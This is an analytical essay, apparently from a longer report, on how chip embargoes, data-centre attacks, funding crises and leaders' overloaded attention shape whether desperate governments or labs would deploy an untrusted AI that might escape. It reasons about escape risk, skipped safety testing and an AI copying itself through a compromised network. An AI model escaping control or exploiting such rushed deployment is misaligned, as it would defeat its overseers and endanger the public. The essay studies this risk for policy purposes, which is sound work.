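A supply shock mainly prevents growth in computing power. It would hurt a company planning a training run ten times larger than its last, and it might delay more dangerous models by years. It would do little to stop an actor who already has a few servers and a model on disk. Few countries have many AI chips, though. According to Epoch AI, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A desperate government elsewhere that had no chips would have to buy them secondhand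 or smuggle them in.

### Russia under embargo

The United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia has had to smuggle chips on a large scale since then. The ban was something like a supply shock that hit only Russia, while the rest of the world kept buying.

The sharp drop in Russia's recorded processor imports, which suggests that the embargo eventually worked, may largely reflect incomplete records. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* cites customs figures showing that Russia imported 37,000 of the two companies' processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before. These are the ordinary processors used in PCs and servers. But TechSpot reports that Rikor, a Russian computer maker, says it bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30% more than in 2023. That is over three times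 the recorded national imports of Intel and AMD processors, a gap that other brands seem unlikely to explain. KSE (2026), a tracker of export controls on Russia, notes that the country no longer publishes its aggregated customs data and that the unofficial records have been incomplete since 2023.

Earlier records are better and show how the chips reached Russia. Russia bought $574 million worth of American chips through Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022, about 75% of its total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russia bypasses China to import $1 trillion worth of US semiconductors*. The trillion in the headline is evidently in Korean won. Smaller amounts came through Türkiye, the Maldives and the United Arab Emirates. One Hong Kong company founded by a Russian citizen sold Russia more than 10,000 American chips in 13 shipments.

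China helped Russia get chips more through its middlemen than by making the chips itself. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* found that Chinese brands accounted for less than 10% of Russia's imports in the most sensitive category, which covers electronics that Russia can't make itself. Most of the integrated circuits still came from American and allied companies, many of which say they obey the export rules.

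AI chips got through as well. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server of this type holds eight AI chips. If all of them arrived fully equipped, Russia received nearly 8,900 chips from a single supplier in five months. That would be enough to run 1,111 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, but a training run as large as Grok 4's would take all of those chips about four and a half years.

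Russia's own models fit this pattern. The banking group Sber and the internet company Yandex have built large language models, but neither has matched the leading American or Chinese ones. Yandex built one of its 2025 models by further training an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which saved it much of the computing. The embargo seems to have kept Russia from competing to build the best AI, but not from running good models made elsewhere.

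The smuggling routes to China are larger still. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 450 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia alone. An actor who needs only 64 chips could hide such a small order in that trade.

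Much less is public about Iran's AI hardware, so the 2026 war offers little evidence on what a smaller country under embargo can run. It provides better evidence on attacks on data centres.

### Destroying or seizing what is already there

In early March 2026 Amazon announced that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks cut off power and started fires, and the water used to fight them caused further damage. These were apparently the first military strikes on large commercial data centres. The data centres housed ordinary cloud services for banks, shops and other businesses, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions.

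Such an attack could destroy all the AI chips of a government that keeps them in one or two buildings, but it could not destroy all of the world's. The largest site that Epoch AI had identified around the end of 2025 had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, or some 4% of the roughly 16 million then running. An attacker would have to destroy dozens of large sites in several countries to cut the total by half. Small sites would also be hard to find, because although a gigawatt data centre is visible from space, a server with eight chips fits in a basement.

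Power cuts also affect large users most. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a diesel generator could run it on about 70 litres of fuel a day. The 77 racks needed for 10,000 long sessions would draw about 10 megawatts, which takes about 70,000 litres a day, or two road tankers, excluding cooling. In a fuel crisis, that diesel would have to come from the army's or hospitals' supply. A desperate leader might accept that for a few weeks but could not hide it from his generals.

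Seizure is different because whoever takes the chips can still use them. A government that has lost access to foreign AI services may still have foreign companies' data centres on its territory, and soldiers can occupy one in an afternoon. Getting it running takes longer, since the owner can lock the software remotely and the engineers may have fled. If the government solves those problems, it could end the crisis with more AI chips than it had before, even as the world's stock shrinks.

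## Money and attention in a crisis

A war or recession cuts revenue, raises borrowing costs, and occupies leaders with fuel shortages, failing banks or casualties. An ambitious AI project may then lose its budget, its engineers and the minister or executive who defended it. If this happens often enough, fewer actors will have an AI to gamble on when things get worse.

AI investment during recent shocks can help show whether crises reduce AI funding, but most of it came from companies that were not close to ruin. The weapons programmes of states in war or famine are therefore a closer match for a desperate leader's choices.

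### AI spending during the oil shock

The four biggest spenders on data centres announced their plans for 2026 around January, before the attack on Iran. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how those plans changed. The plans cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money goes on computing. Where a company gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Capital spending planned for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | October | Change |
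|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 | up to +21% |
| Meta | 125 | 140 | +12% |
| Google | 180 | 200 | +11% |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +10% |
| All four | at least 645 | 730 | up to +13% |

After eight months of war, all four planned to spend more than they had before it began. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft was the only one to trim its plans after July, by $5 billion, but not because it lacked money or customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, mentioned delays in getting capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. Some of the extra spending probably went on higher prices for memory and chips, so the increase overstates the growth in computing power.

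Oil at $100 a barrel had little effect on the cost of AI because energy is a small part of that cost. A server with eight H100s uses about 87,600 kilowatt-hours in a year. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $8,800. If the price doubled, the owner would pay another $8,800 a year to run a machine that cost perhaps $300,000.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less sure in the spring that AI investment would hold up. In April, the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) described the war as significantly counteracting the technology investment that had been supporting growth. The *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reported that AI demand was helping the countries that supply the technology, while the war was hurting energy importers. In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025 but slightly above its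 July forecast, and attributed most of the improvement to AI investment.

AI investment was one of several things that supported growth. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) quotes an IMF official's estimate that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves, switched suppliers and cut consumption. Still, the largest oil disruption on record coincided with the largest AI spending on record, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a global shock deprives AI of money.

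A financial crash might do so. The four companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Alphabet's shares had just fallen 13% in a day. Depending on investors leaves such companies more exposed to a panic than they were in January.

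Google also has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. In a crash, such commitments would keep a company paying suppliers for a while, even if it no longer wanted the goods. They could also ruin a company that lost its income. So a crash that began in AI could both cut investment and push the owners of the most capable models towards bankruptcy. The IMF has modelled part of this. In its scenario, AI fails to raise productivity, investment drops sharply, and world output is 1.1% lower by 2028.

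### The pandemic and the rate rises of 2022

AI investment also grew through the pandemic. Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) reported that it rose by 40% in 2020, compared with 12% the year before. Later data make the jump look much bigger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at $103 billion in 2019 and $222 billion in 2020. (Both figures include mergers and share offerings, so a few large deals can move them a long way.)

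Much of the new money went to projects that might help with the emergency. Private investment in AI for drug discovery reached $13.8 billion, 4.5 times the 2019 figure. But investors funded only about 700 new AI start-ups in 2020, down from nearly 4,500 in 2017, though the decline had started before the pandemic. American job advertisements for AI work fell from about 325,000 to 300,000.

Central banks made borrowing almost free in 2020, then raised interest rates in 2022. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4% that year. Corporate AI investment fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, a drop of 44% in two years. Private AI investment, which leaves out mergers and stock-market listings, fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023).

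Higher interest rates are the most obvious explanation for the fall in investment, although Ray Perrault, who helped to run the index, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) only that investment in start-ups of all kinds had fallen. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits most, and an AI start-up with no revenue gets nearly all its value from distant profits. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, and $61 at 5%. If the profit is only a year away, the same rise in rates lowers its value from $98 to $95.

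The slump barely affected the leading developers. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in the company in January 2023. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 while moving resources to AI. Total investment is therefore a better measure of how many companies get funded than of how fast the best models improve.

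### Who runs out of money

A study of about 13,000 French firms by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012) helps explain this split. During slumps, firms that could borrow freely devoted a larger share of their investment to research, while firms that had trouble getting credit devoted a smaller share.

A weak AI laboratory belongs with the second group. Suppose it has $600 million, spends $50 million a month and plans to raise more in nine months. If a crash drives investors away, it will reach that date with three months of cash left. It can stop training new models, lay off staff or sell itself. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired most of its staff. In a crash there may be no such buyer, and a laboratory with a powerful model and no honourable way out looks more like a leader who is losing a war.

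States differ just as much. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects growth in developing and emerging economies to slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026. The IMF expects the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by around 16% and Iran's by 7.6%. Kuwait and Qatar have huge savings to fall back on, but Iraq has much less. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

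Ministers facing losses like Iraq's will probably postpone a national AI laboratory. But they could still find a few million dollars for computers to run a model that has already been trained, and armies tend to lose less funding than other departments when money runs short in wartime. The IMF warned in its April report that governments may cut social spending to build up their defences. An army AI project may therefore keep its budget even if hospitals and schools face cuts.

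Staff can be harder to keep than money. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left that year and were abroad. The government had already offered tax breaks and exemptions from the call-up to keep the rest. Losing that many workers would be a serious problem for a country trying to develop its own frontier model, but a small team can run a model that somebody else has trained.

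### Germany's bomb and Germany's rocket

Germany began military research on uranium in 1939. In December 1941, as its offensive against Moscow failed, the army's head of research, Erich Schumann, told the scientists that, given the shortages of men and materials, their work was justified only if it was sure to be useful soon. The army gave up control of the project early in 1942.

In June 1942 Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg about building an atomic bomb. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg said it would take at least two years even with full support. By the autumn the estimate was three or four years, and Speer gave up on the bomb but kept funding reactor research. Germany spent about 8 million marks, or roughly $2 million, on nuclear work during the war, while the American bomb project cost about $2 billion.

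Speer's government gave much more support to the V-2, a ballistic missile that carried about a tonne of explosive. It first flew successfully in October 1942. Hitler approved mass production that December and gave the missile top priority in July 1943, after the defeats at Stalingrad and in Tunisia. According to the historian Michael Neufeld, the programme cost about $500 million, some 250 times what Germany spent on nuclear research.

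The V-2 missile did not save Germany from defeat. Germany first fired it at Paris and London in September 1944 and launched about 3,000 in all. Together they carried less explosive than British bombers could drop on a German city in a single night by 1945. The missiles killed fewer people than died making them, and most of the workers who died were concentration camp prisoners.

The rocket also arrived later than an atomic bomb would have on Heisenberg's most optimistic estimate of two years. But by the end of 1942 the rocket engineers had a working missile, while Heisenberg had only a theory. Leaders fund the project they expect to save them in time, and they may be wrong about which one will.

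The bomb and rocket programmes differed in more than their payoff dates. A bomb would have needed vast new factories, while the army had been building up its rocket centre since the 1930s and had powerful officers to defend it. German armies were still advancing in June 1942, so Speer was preparing for a long war rather than trying to avoid imminent defeat.

### North Korea in the famine

North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil in 1991, and the famine that followed in the mid-1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. Kim Jong Il's government did not give up its nuclear programme. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production, but it kept the spent fuel, and later in the decade it secretly bought uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan. It fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. Kim reportedly acknowledged afterwards that the launch had cost hundreds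 of millions of dollars and that he had known his people were not eating properly.

South Korean government estimates of the total cost of North Korea's nuclear programme range from $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion. The political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland found that North Korea cut its commercial food imports as foreign aid arrived, and that in 1999 it bought about 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan.

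The programme won concessions long before its first nuclear test, which came only in October 2006, twelve years after the freeze. In return for the freeze, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and help in building two reactors. Speer refused to wait for results that late, but Kim had the promise of aid in the meantime. He could also wait longer, because the famine was killing his subjects without bringing an army to his capital.

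### The payoff date

These cases suggest that a crisis cuts projects that would pay off late and protects those that promise rescue soon. What counts as late depends on how long the leader expects to last. Suppose he has a chance h of falling in any given year. The chance that he will still be in power when a project pays off, T years from now, is (1 − h)ᵀ. If success would be worth V to him, the project is worth its cost K when

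**V × (1 − h)ᵀ > K**

A leader with a 40% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting four years, so he has little use for a weapon that takes that long to build. A leader whose yearly risk is 5% has a 54% chance of lasting twelve years, so a project as slow as North Korea's may still make sense to him.

The formula also implies that a cheap project, which has a small K, can survive even if its benefits come very late. Stalin's government restarted Soviet uranium research in September 1942, while German troops were fighting inside Stalingrad. This would contradict the simple version of the rule if the project had been expensive, but the new laboratory still had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1944. The Soviet Union began spending heavily on a bomb only in August 1945, when the war was over.

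Britain is a cleaner test. After Germany attacked France in May 1940, the aircraft minister, Lord Beaverbrook, gave priority to five types of aircraft already in production. This delayed newer types, including the heavy bombers that Britain later relied on. He relaxed the policy once the danger of invasion eased.

Germany did something similar while it was winning. In February 1940 Hermann Göring ordered the arms industry to concentrate on weapons that would be ready in 1940 or early 1941, because he expected the war to end soon. So a near deadline seems to matter more than desperation.

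These cases are still weak evidence for a law of politics. They are few, and historians pay more attention to famous weapons than to forgotten ones. Nobody knows how likely each leader thought their own fall was, so it is easy to pick a value of h afterwards that fits the case. North Korea supports the rule only if we assume that Kim had time to spare. The British case is stronger evidence, because Beaverbrook's priorities changed within months as the danger rose and fell.

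### Training a model or switching one on

The benefits of training a new frontier model come late. The training run alone takes months, and an actor that first has to build a data centre might need 18 months in total. A leader with a 10% chance of losing power each month has a 15% chance of staying in power that long. The same leader has a 90% chance of staying in power for one month, which might be enough time for engineers to get an open-weight model running at far lower cost.

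A shortage of money should therefore stop him from training an AI long before it stops him from using one. It might even make him more eager to use a foreign model, since he can no longer hope to build a better one.

The same arithmetic discourages safety work. OpenAI spent about six months trying to make GPT-4 safer before releasing it. The leader in this example has only a 53% chance of lasting that long, so he would probably skip most of the tests. The German air ministry made a comparable choice with the Heinkel 162, a cheap jet fighter ordered in September 1944. The first one flew on 6 December. Four days later, bad glue caused part of a wing to break off in flight, killing the pilot, but production continued.

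Skipping the tests can also deter a leader from using an AI. In the enlistment inequality, he accepts an AI if the harm he assigns to its escape is below his gain in survival divided by the chance of escape. Suppose the gain is 0.20, and he would put the chance of escape at 10% after careful testing but puts it at 20% without testing. Skipping the tests then lowers his cut-off for that harm from 2 to 1, so a cautious leader might refuse. A leader who hopes for the best won't revise his estimate, and he will take the same gamble with a less reliable AI.

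Getting much use out of an AI takes more than switching it on. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI that companies may need to invest up to ten times as much in new procedures and training as in the technology, and that their productivity can fall before it rises. An army in retreat can't easily tolerate such a fall. It therefore has more reason to use AI for tasks that need little reorganisation, such as planning or breaking into an enemy's networks, than to give an AI command of troops who have never worked with it.

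### Leaders with no time to think

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that abundant information makes attention scarce. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied the idea to governments in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Ministries can work on thousands of problems at once, but urgent ones go to a small group of leaders who can deal with only a few at a time.

In a crisis, an AI proposal may never reach a country's leaders. A president occupied with wartime fuel rationing and calls to allies may postpone the meeting about it until the war is over, which would prevent some gambles. But if the meeting does take place, he may give the plan ten minutes instead of a week, and the adviser who would have found the flaw in it may be busy elsewhere.

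A crisis could make desperate AI gambles more or less likely, because fewer proposals may reach someone who can approve them, but that person may approve a larger share. Suppose that in calm times half of all proposals reach this person, who approves 20% of them, so 10% of all proposals go ahead. If overload means that only 20% arrive but the person approves 60% of those, 12% go ahead. If the person approves only 40%, 8% go ahead. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no good measurements of the real ones.

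Delegation makes overload more dangerous. A leader who cannot review every decision leaves more of them to subordinates. If ten commanders each have the authority to put an untrusted AI in charge of their own networks, and each has an independent 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 26%. Each commander controls less than the president, but a single compromised network may be enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere.

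The Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is the most relevant recent example, though the facts are in dispute. *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly gave officers broad permission to rely on Lavender's lists, after checking a few hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike.

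At that pace, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes per name. The army denied using AI to identify militants, and said that Lavender was a database and that analysts had to check each target independently. Israel was not facing defeat, and no one suggested that Lavender had aims of its own. But if the officers' account is right, a powerful, well-staffed army cut its checks to seconds within weeks of an attack.

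Organisations can also adopt cheap systems without much attention from senior staff. In March 2020 England's health service hired the American software company Palantir to help organise its pandemic data for £1, without competitive bidding. That December Palantir won a two-year contract worth about £23 million, and in 2023 it led the group that won one worth up to £330 million. The software was not an untrusted AI, and the last contract did go through a competition, but by then Palantir had been working inside the health service for more than three years.

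## Shared losses and caution under threat

Shortages of chips, money and attention can prevent leaders from taking a gamble they want to take. A shock may also leave them less willing to gamble than their situation would suggest. A government's chance of losing a war depends on its strength relative to its enemy's, so a crisis that weakens both equally brings it no closer to defeat. People under threat also sometimes become more cautious, even when a reckless plan might be their only chance.

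### Losing to someone

Sawada (2025), in *Natural Disasters, Asymmetric Exposure, and War*, assumes that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources. The table applies that rule to a country with 30 units of strength and an enemy with 70.

| What the shock does | Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 30 | 70 | 30% |
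| Halves both sides | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Takes 20 units from each | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Halves only the weaker side | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| Halves only the stronger side | 30 | 35 | 46% |

A shock that halves both sides' strength leaves the weaker country's chances unchanged, but only because both lose the same proportion. If each side instead loses 20 units, a country that started with 30 loses two-thirds of its strength, while an enemy that started with more than 60 loses less than a third.

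Suppose the weaker country's leader keeps power only if he wins, so s in the enlistment inequality is 0.30. An untrusted AI would raise his chances to q = 0.40, with a 20% chance of escape. He enlists it if he puts the cost of an escape below 0.5. After a shock that halves both sides, that cut-off is still 0.5. After one that halves only his side, it rises to 1.1. (This assumes that the AI would still raise his chances to 0.40, which might be true of one that attacks the enemy's networks. An AI that mainly makes his own troops more effective would be worth less to him once he had fewer troops.)

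The argument applies only to actors whose danger comes from a rival. A company fails when it can't pay its debts, and a crash doesn't reduce what it owes. If it has assets of $100 million and owes $80 million, a crash that cuts every company's assets by 30% makes it insolvent, even though its competitors lost the same share. A leader who fears hungry crowds or his own generals is in a similar position.

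### Posen's pandemic peace

The political scientist Barry Posen applied this reasoning to COVID-19 in his April 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Do Pandemics Promote Peace?* He started from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's observation that both sides usually expect to do well when a war begins. A pessimistic side has a reason to negotiate and may accept a poor bargain to avoid a fight. Bargaining can still fail if one side suddenly gains a large advantage, because its demands may rise faster than the other side can meet them. Posen wrote that the virus was weakening the great and middle powers "more or less equally". None of them would gain that kind of advantage, so he expected the odds of a war between major powers to fall, probably for years.

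Posen gave several reasons for the pessimism. Soldiers and sailors live close together and infect each other, as the crews of American and French aircraft carriers had just done. More importantly, economies pay for armies, and the major economies were shrinking fast. He expected governments to come out of the pandemic with huge debts, and their citizens to want protection from disease and unemployment more than military adventures abroad.

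Walt (2020), in *Will a Global Depression Trigger Another World War?*, largely agreed. The United States has had 40 or more recessions and perhaps 20 wars with other states, most of them unrelated to its economy. But Walt cited Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 as an exception. Iraq was in terrible economic shape after its war with Iran and owed Kuwait a lot of money, and Kuwait was rich in oil and easy to conquer. Walt also thought war more likely when a state believes the balance of power is shifting against it and that it can still reverse the shift by acting now. Perkoski, in *The Stability-Instability Pandemic*, expected fewer wars between states but more within them. He also warned that countries would recover at different speeds, which would give some the temporary advantage that Posen thought the virus had ruled out.

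Posen's argument doesn't account for desperate leaders. In it, a pessimistic leader makes concessions because he prefers a bad deal to a lost war. A leader who expects prison or death after a bad deal has no such preference, and the more pessimistic he is about the war, the less he loses by gambling. Paparella (2020), in *What political psychology tells us about the likelihood of war post-pandemic*, raised the related objection that feelings of weakness and humiliation can increase a country's preference for war. Even so, Paparella expected the United States to try to isolate and weaken China gradually, because China was too strong to confront at once.

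No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since Posen wrote, but that is weak evidence for his argument because they hadn't fought one for decades before the pandemic either. Smaller conflicts still broke out. Indian and Chinese troops fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley in June 2020, and at least 24 died. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh that September and won in 44 days. In Ethiopia, the pandemic helped to start a war. The federal government postponed elections because of the virus, the Tigray region held its own anyway, and fighting began two months later. Walt wrote in 2020 that it was hardly the time for Russia to seize more of Ukraine, because the costs would outweigh the gains. He may have been right about the costs, but Russia invaded less than two years later.

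### Counting battles during the pandemic

Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, tested whether fighting fell as the virus spread. They counted weekly battles in each country from January 2018 to the end of April 2020. Countries recorded their first cases at different times, so Mehrl and Thurner could compare countries that already had the virus with those that did not yet, after allowing for each country's usual level of fighting.

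Mehrl and Thurner found almost no change in the number of battles worldwide. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect of a first Covid-19 case ran from 2.9 fewer battles a week to 1.9 more, and for a lockdown from 3.0 fewer to 7.2 more. The effects differed greatly by region. Battles became rarer in Southeast Asia and the Caucasus after the first cases, while lockdowns in the Middle East led to about 20 more battles a week in each country. They note that foreign forces were cutting back their operations in Syria and Iraq at the time, which may have made it easier for rebels to operate.

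The number of battles worldwide did fall as the virus spread. The study's method can't show whether the pandemic was responsible, because it strips out any change that affects every country in the same week. This seriously limits it as a test of Posen's argument, which is about a shock that strikes everyone together. The data also cover only the first few months, and journalists under lockdown may have missed some of the fighting.

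Appeals to a common enemy did not achieve much. In March 2020 the United Nations called for a worldwide ceasefire. *Covid-19 als Chance für den Frieden?* (Bank and Kurtenbach, 2020) reports that 171 governments welcomed the call, but violence in the main conflict areas did not fall broadly, even briefly. *When Covid‐19 meets conflict* reviews early research that seems to point to more conflict during the pandemic, although protests and riots became less common at first.

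### Floods, droughts and civil wars

Slettebak (2012), in *Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict*, tested whether storms, floods and droughts help explain where civil wars have begun since 1950. Science Norway reports that he matched nearly 8,000 disasters with conflicts that broke out in the same year or the next. After accounting for other known causes, he found that countries hit by disasters had a lower risk of civil war.

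Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel found the opposite when they combined 60 studies in 2013. They estimated that conflict between groups became about 14% more frequent when temperature or rainfall moved one standard deviation towards greater heat or more extreme rain. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues criticised this choice of studies and, as Sawada notes, got mixed results when they repeated the analysis.

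El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, is closer to a global shock than a single flood is, because it brings heat and drought to many tropical countries in the same year. Hsiang, Kyle Meng and Mark Cane found in 2011 that the countries most affected had about a 6% yearly risk of a new civil conflict during El Niño and 3% during its cooler opposite, La Niña. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes a newer study that also found a generally higher risk during El Niño. So a shock that countries share can still start wars inside them, perhaps because it rarely hurts a government and its rebels equally.

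*Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) compares who gained and who lost in 21 armed conflicts that were already under way when a major climate disaster struck. Six escalated, seven became less intense and eight did not change. Ide's book adds other disasters, such as earthquakes, for a total of 36 cases. Its reviewer in Ethics & International Affairs reports that half of these disasters had no effect on the fighting and that the other half split evenly between escalation and de-escalation.

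Fighting tended to escalate when the disaster shifted the balance of power and one side, usually the rebels, stepped up its military efforts. It declined when the disaster weakened at least one side and the other couldn't take advantage. In *Climate change, disasters and armed conflict*, Ide explains that Pakistan's 2010 floods held back both the army and the Pakistani Taliban. With a fifth of the country under water, they could hardly move their fighters, and both had to provide relief. The Taliban also received fewer volunteers and donations. In Uganda, by contrast, the drought of 1999 to 2001 left the Lord's Resistance Army short of food, and it attacked civilians more often to take the food they no longer gave it.

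These results fit Posen's logic fairly well. They come from few cases, so the difference between six and seven isn't meaningful. They also cover only conflicts already under way, so they can't show whether disasters start new ones. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) reports that disasters raise that risk only in countries with large populations, ethnic groups without political power, and low development. In such countries, almost a third of new conflicts between 1980 and 2016 began within seven days of a disaster.

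Sawada suggests another reason for the conflicting statistics. A group that expects the next drought to hurt it more than its rival has a reason to attack before the drought. The war then starts in a year without a disaster, so disaster years look more peaceful. A government that expects to suffer most in the next fuel crisis might likewise enlist an AI while it still has electricity and staff. Seeing fewer gambles during the crisis would therefore not prove that the crisis had prevented them.

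Disasters also had much of their calming effect by physically hindering armies. Floods kept soldiers off the roads in Pakistan. Berman and Tischler note in *After the Calamity* that Sparta invaded the land around Athens in most years from 431 to 425 BC but stayed away in 429 and 426, after major outbreaks of plague there. A few engineers running an AI on a couple of servers don't need passable roads and can work far from anyone who is ill. The evidence from armies therefore probably overstates how much a flood or an epidemic would discourage an AI gamble.

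### Unequal losses in 2026

The energy crisis of 2026 was global, but it hurt some countries far more than others. The Arab Gulf monarchies import more than 80% of their calories through the Strait of Hormuz, and by mid-March the war had disrupted 70% of their food imports. Only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could send some of their oil by another route. China, India, Japan and South Korea had been buying about three-quarters of the oil exported from the region. The Philippines declared a state of emergency on 24 March, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam ran seriously short of fuel. The United States produces most of its own oil. Researchers at Brown University estimated in May that higher fuel prices had cost the average American household a little over $300, a small loss compared with the deep recessions the IMF expects in Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar.

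A country's motive to gamble depends on how its losses compare with its rival's. India had larger fuel reserves than Pakistan. South Korea relied heavily on Gulf oil, while North Korea gets most of its oil from China and Russia. Russia exports oil by routes that avoid Hormuz, so high prices help it pay for its war, whereas Ukraine has to import most of its fuel.

Such differences don't cancel out between rivals that started level, even though one pulls ahead when the other falls behind. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and an untrusted AI would give either of them only 45% because of the risk of escape, so neither wants to use it. A shock then halves one side's strength, cutting its chance to 33%. Its cut-off for the cost of an escape rises from below zero to almost 0.6. The other side's chance rises to 67%, but it already had no wish to gamble, so this doesn't make a gamble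 less likely. An unequal shock reduces the motive to gamble only when it mainly hurts the stronger side of a lopsided contest. That can happen, but poor countries with few reserves usually suffer most.

An actor that falls behind may turn to outsiders it has little reason to trust. Berman and Tischler describe an epidemic before 1620 that killed most of the people along the coast of what is now Massachusetts. It devastated the Wampanoag confederacy but did not reach its rivals, the Narragansett. In 1621 a Wampanoag leader, Massasoit, made an alliance with the English settlers at Plymouth, only about fifty of whom had survived the winter. The peace lasted for decades, but more settlers kept arriving, and in 1675 Massasoit's son Metacom went to war with them and lost. This resembles AI enlistment more closely than most wars do, because the outsiders were weak and useful at first and only later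 became too strong to resist. Massasoit could hardly have foreseen that, and he may have had no better choice.

### Falling back on habit

The enlistment inequality assumes that a leader calculates, but many people under threat stop looking for new ideas and repeat what they have done before. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton called this *threat rigidity* in a 1981 article that drew on research into individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that people who feel threatened take in less information and rely more on what they already believe. In organisations, control also passes to fewer people at the top, who insist on existing procedures. Both changes make people more likely to respond in the way they have practised most, which helps if the threat is familiar but can be fatal if circumstances have changed.

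An army that has never let an AI command its troops would therefore be unlikely to start when its front collapses. But if its officers already use an AI every day, the familiar response is to rely on it more. Threat rigidity could then speed up the gradual enlistment that the AI Futures Project imagined. A leader who listens to fewer advisers is also less likely to hear that the AI is dangerous.

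The last months of Nazi Germany seem to fit this pattern. In December 1944 Hitler used much of his remaining reserve for an attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills where German tanks had broken through in 1940. The attack was a desperate gamble, but it also repeated his greatest success. Germany had also made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies lacked, but never used it in battle. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than threat rigidity here, because German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Enlisting an untrusted AI might look safer to such a leader than using nerve agents, because the enemy would have no obvious way to retaliate in kind.

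### Caution at the point of extinction

In 1992, James March and Zur Shapira offered a more exact account of caution near ruin. In their model, a decision-maker focuses either on a target he hopes to reach or on the point at which his resources run out. He takes bigger risks the further he is below the target if he is focused on reaching it, but smaller risks the closer he is to running out if he is focused on survival. The same person can therefore go from reckless to cautious when his attention shifts from the target to survival.

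March and Shapira measured risk as the spread of possible changes in a decision maker's resources. Suppose he has 10 units left and won't survive if they fall below zero. Over the next year, his resources will change by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 if he is careful and 20 if he takes a big risk. If the average change is zero, he has a 98% chance of surviving the year if he is careful and a 69% chance if he takes the big risk. But if he is losing 15 units a year on average, he has a 16% chance if he is careful and a 40% chance if he takes the big risk.

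So a leader who cares only about survival should be cautious as long as caution lets him survive, and should gamble once it no longer does. This reconciles March and Shapira's model with gambling for resurrection. It also suggests that the length of a shock matters. A government with three months of fuel has good reason to wait out a two-month blockade, but not one it expects to last for years.

Pino Audia and Henrich Greve found some support for the model in a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders. After poor results, small firms became less willing to expand their yards, a risky investment. Large firms did not, presumably because they were in less danger of failing.

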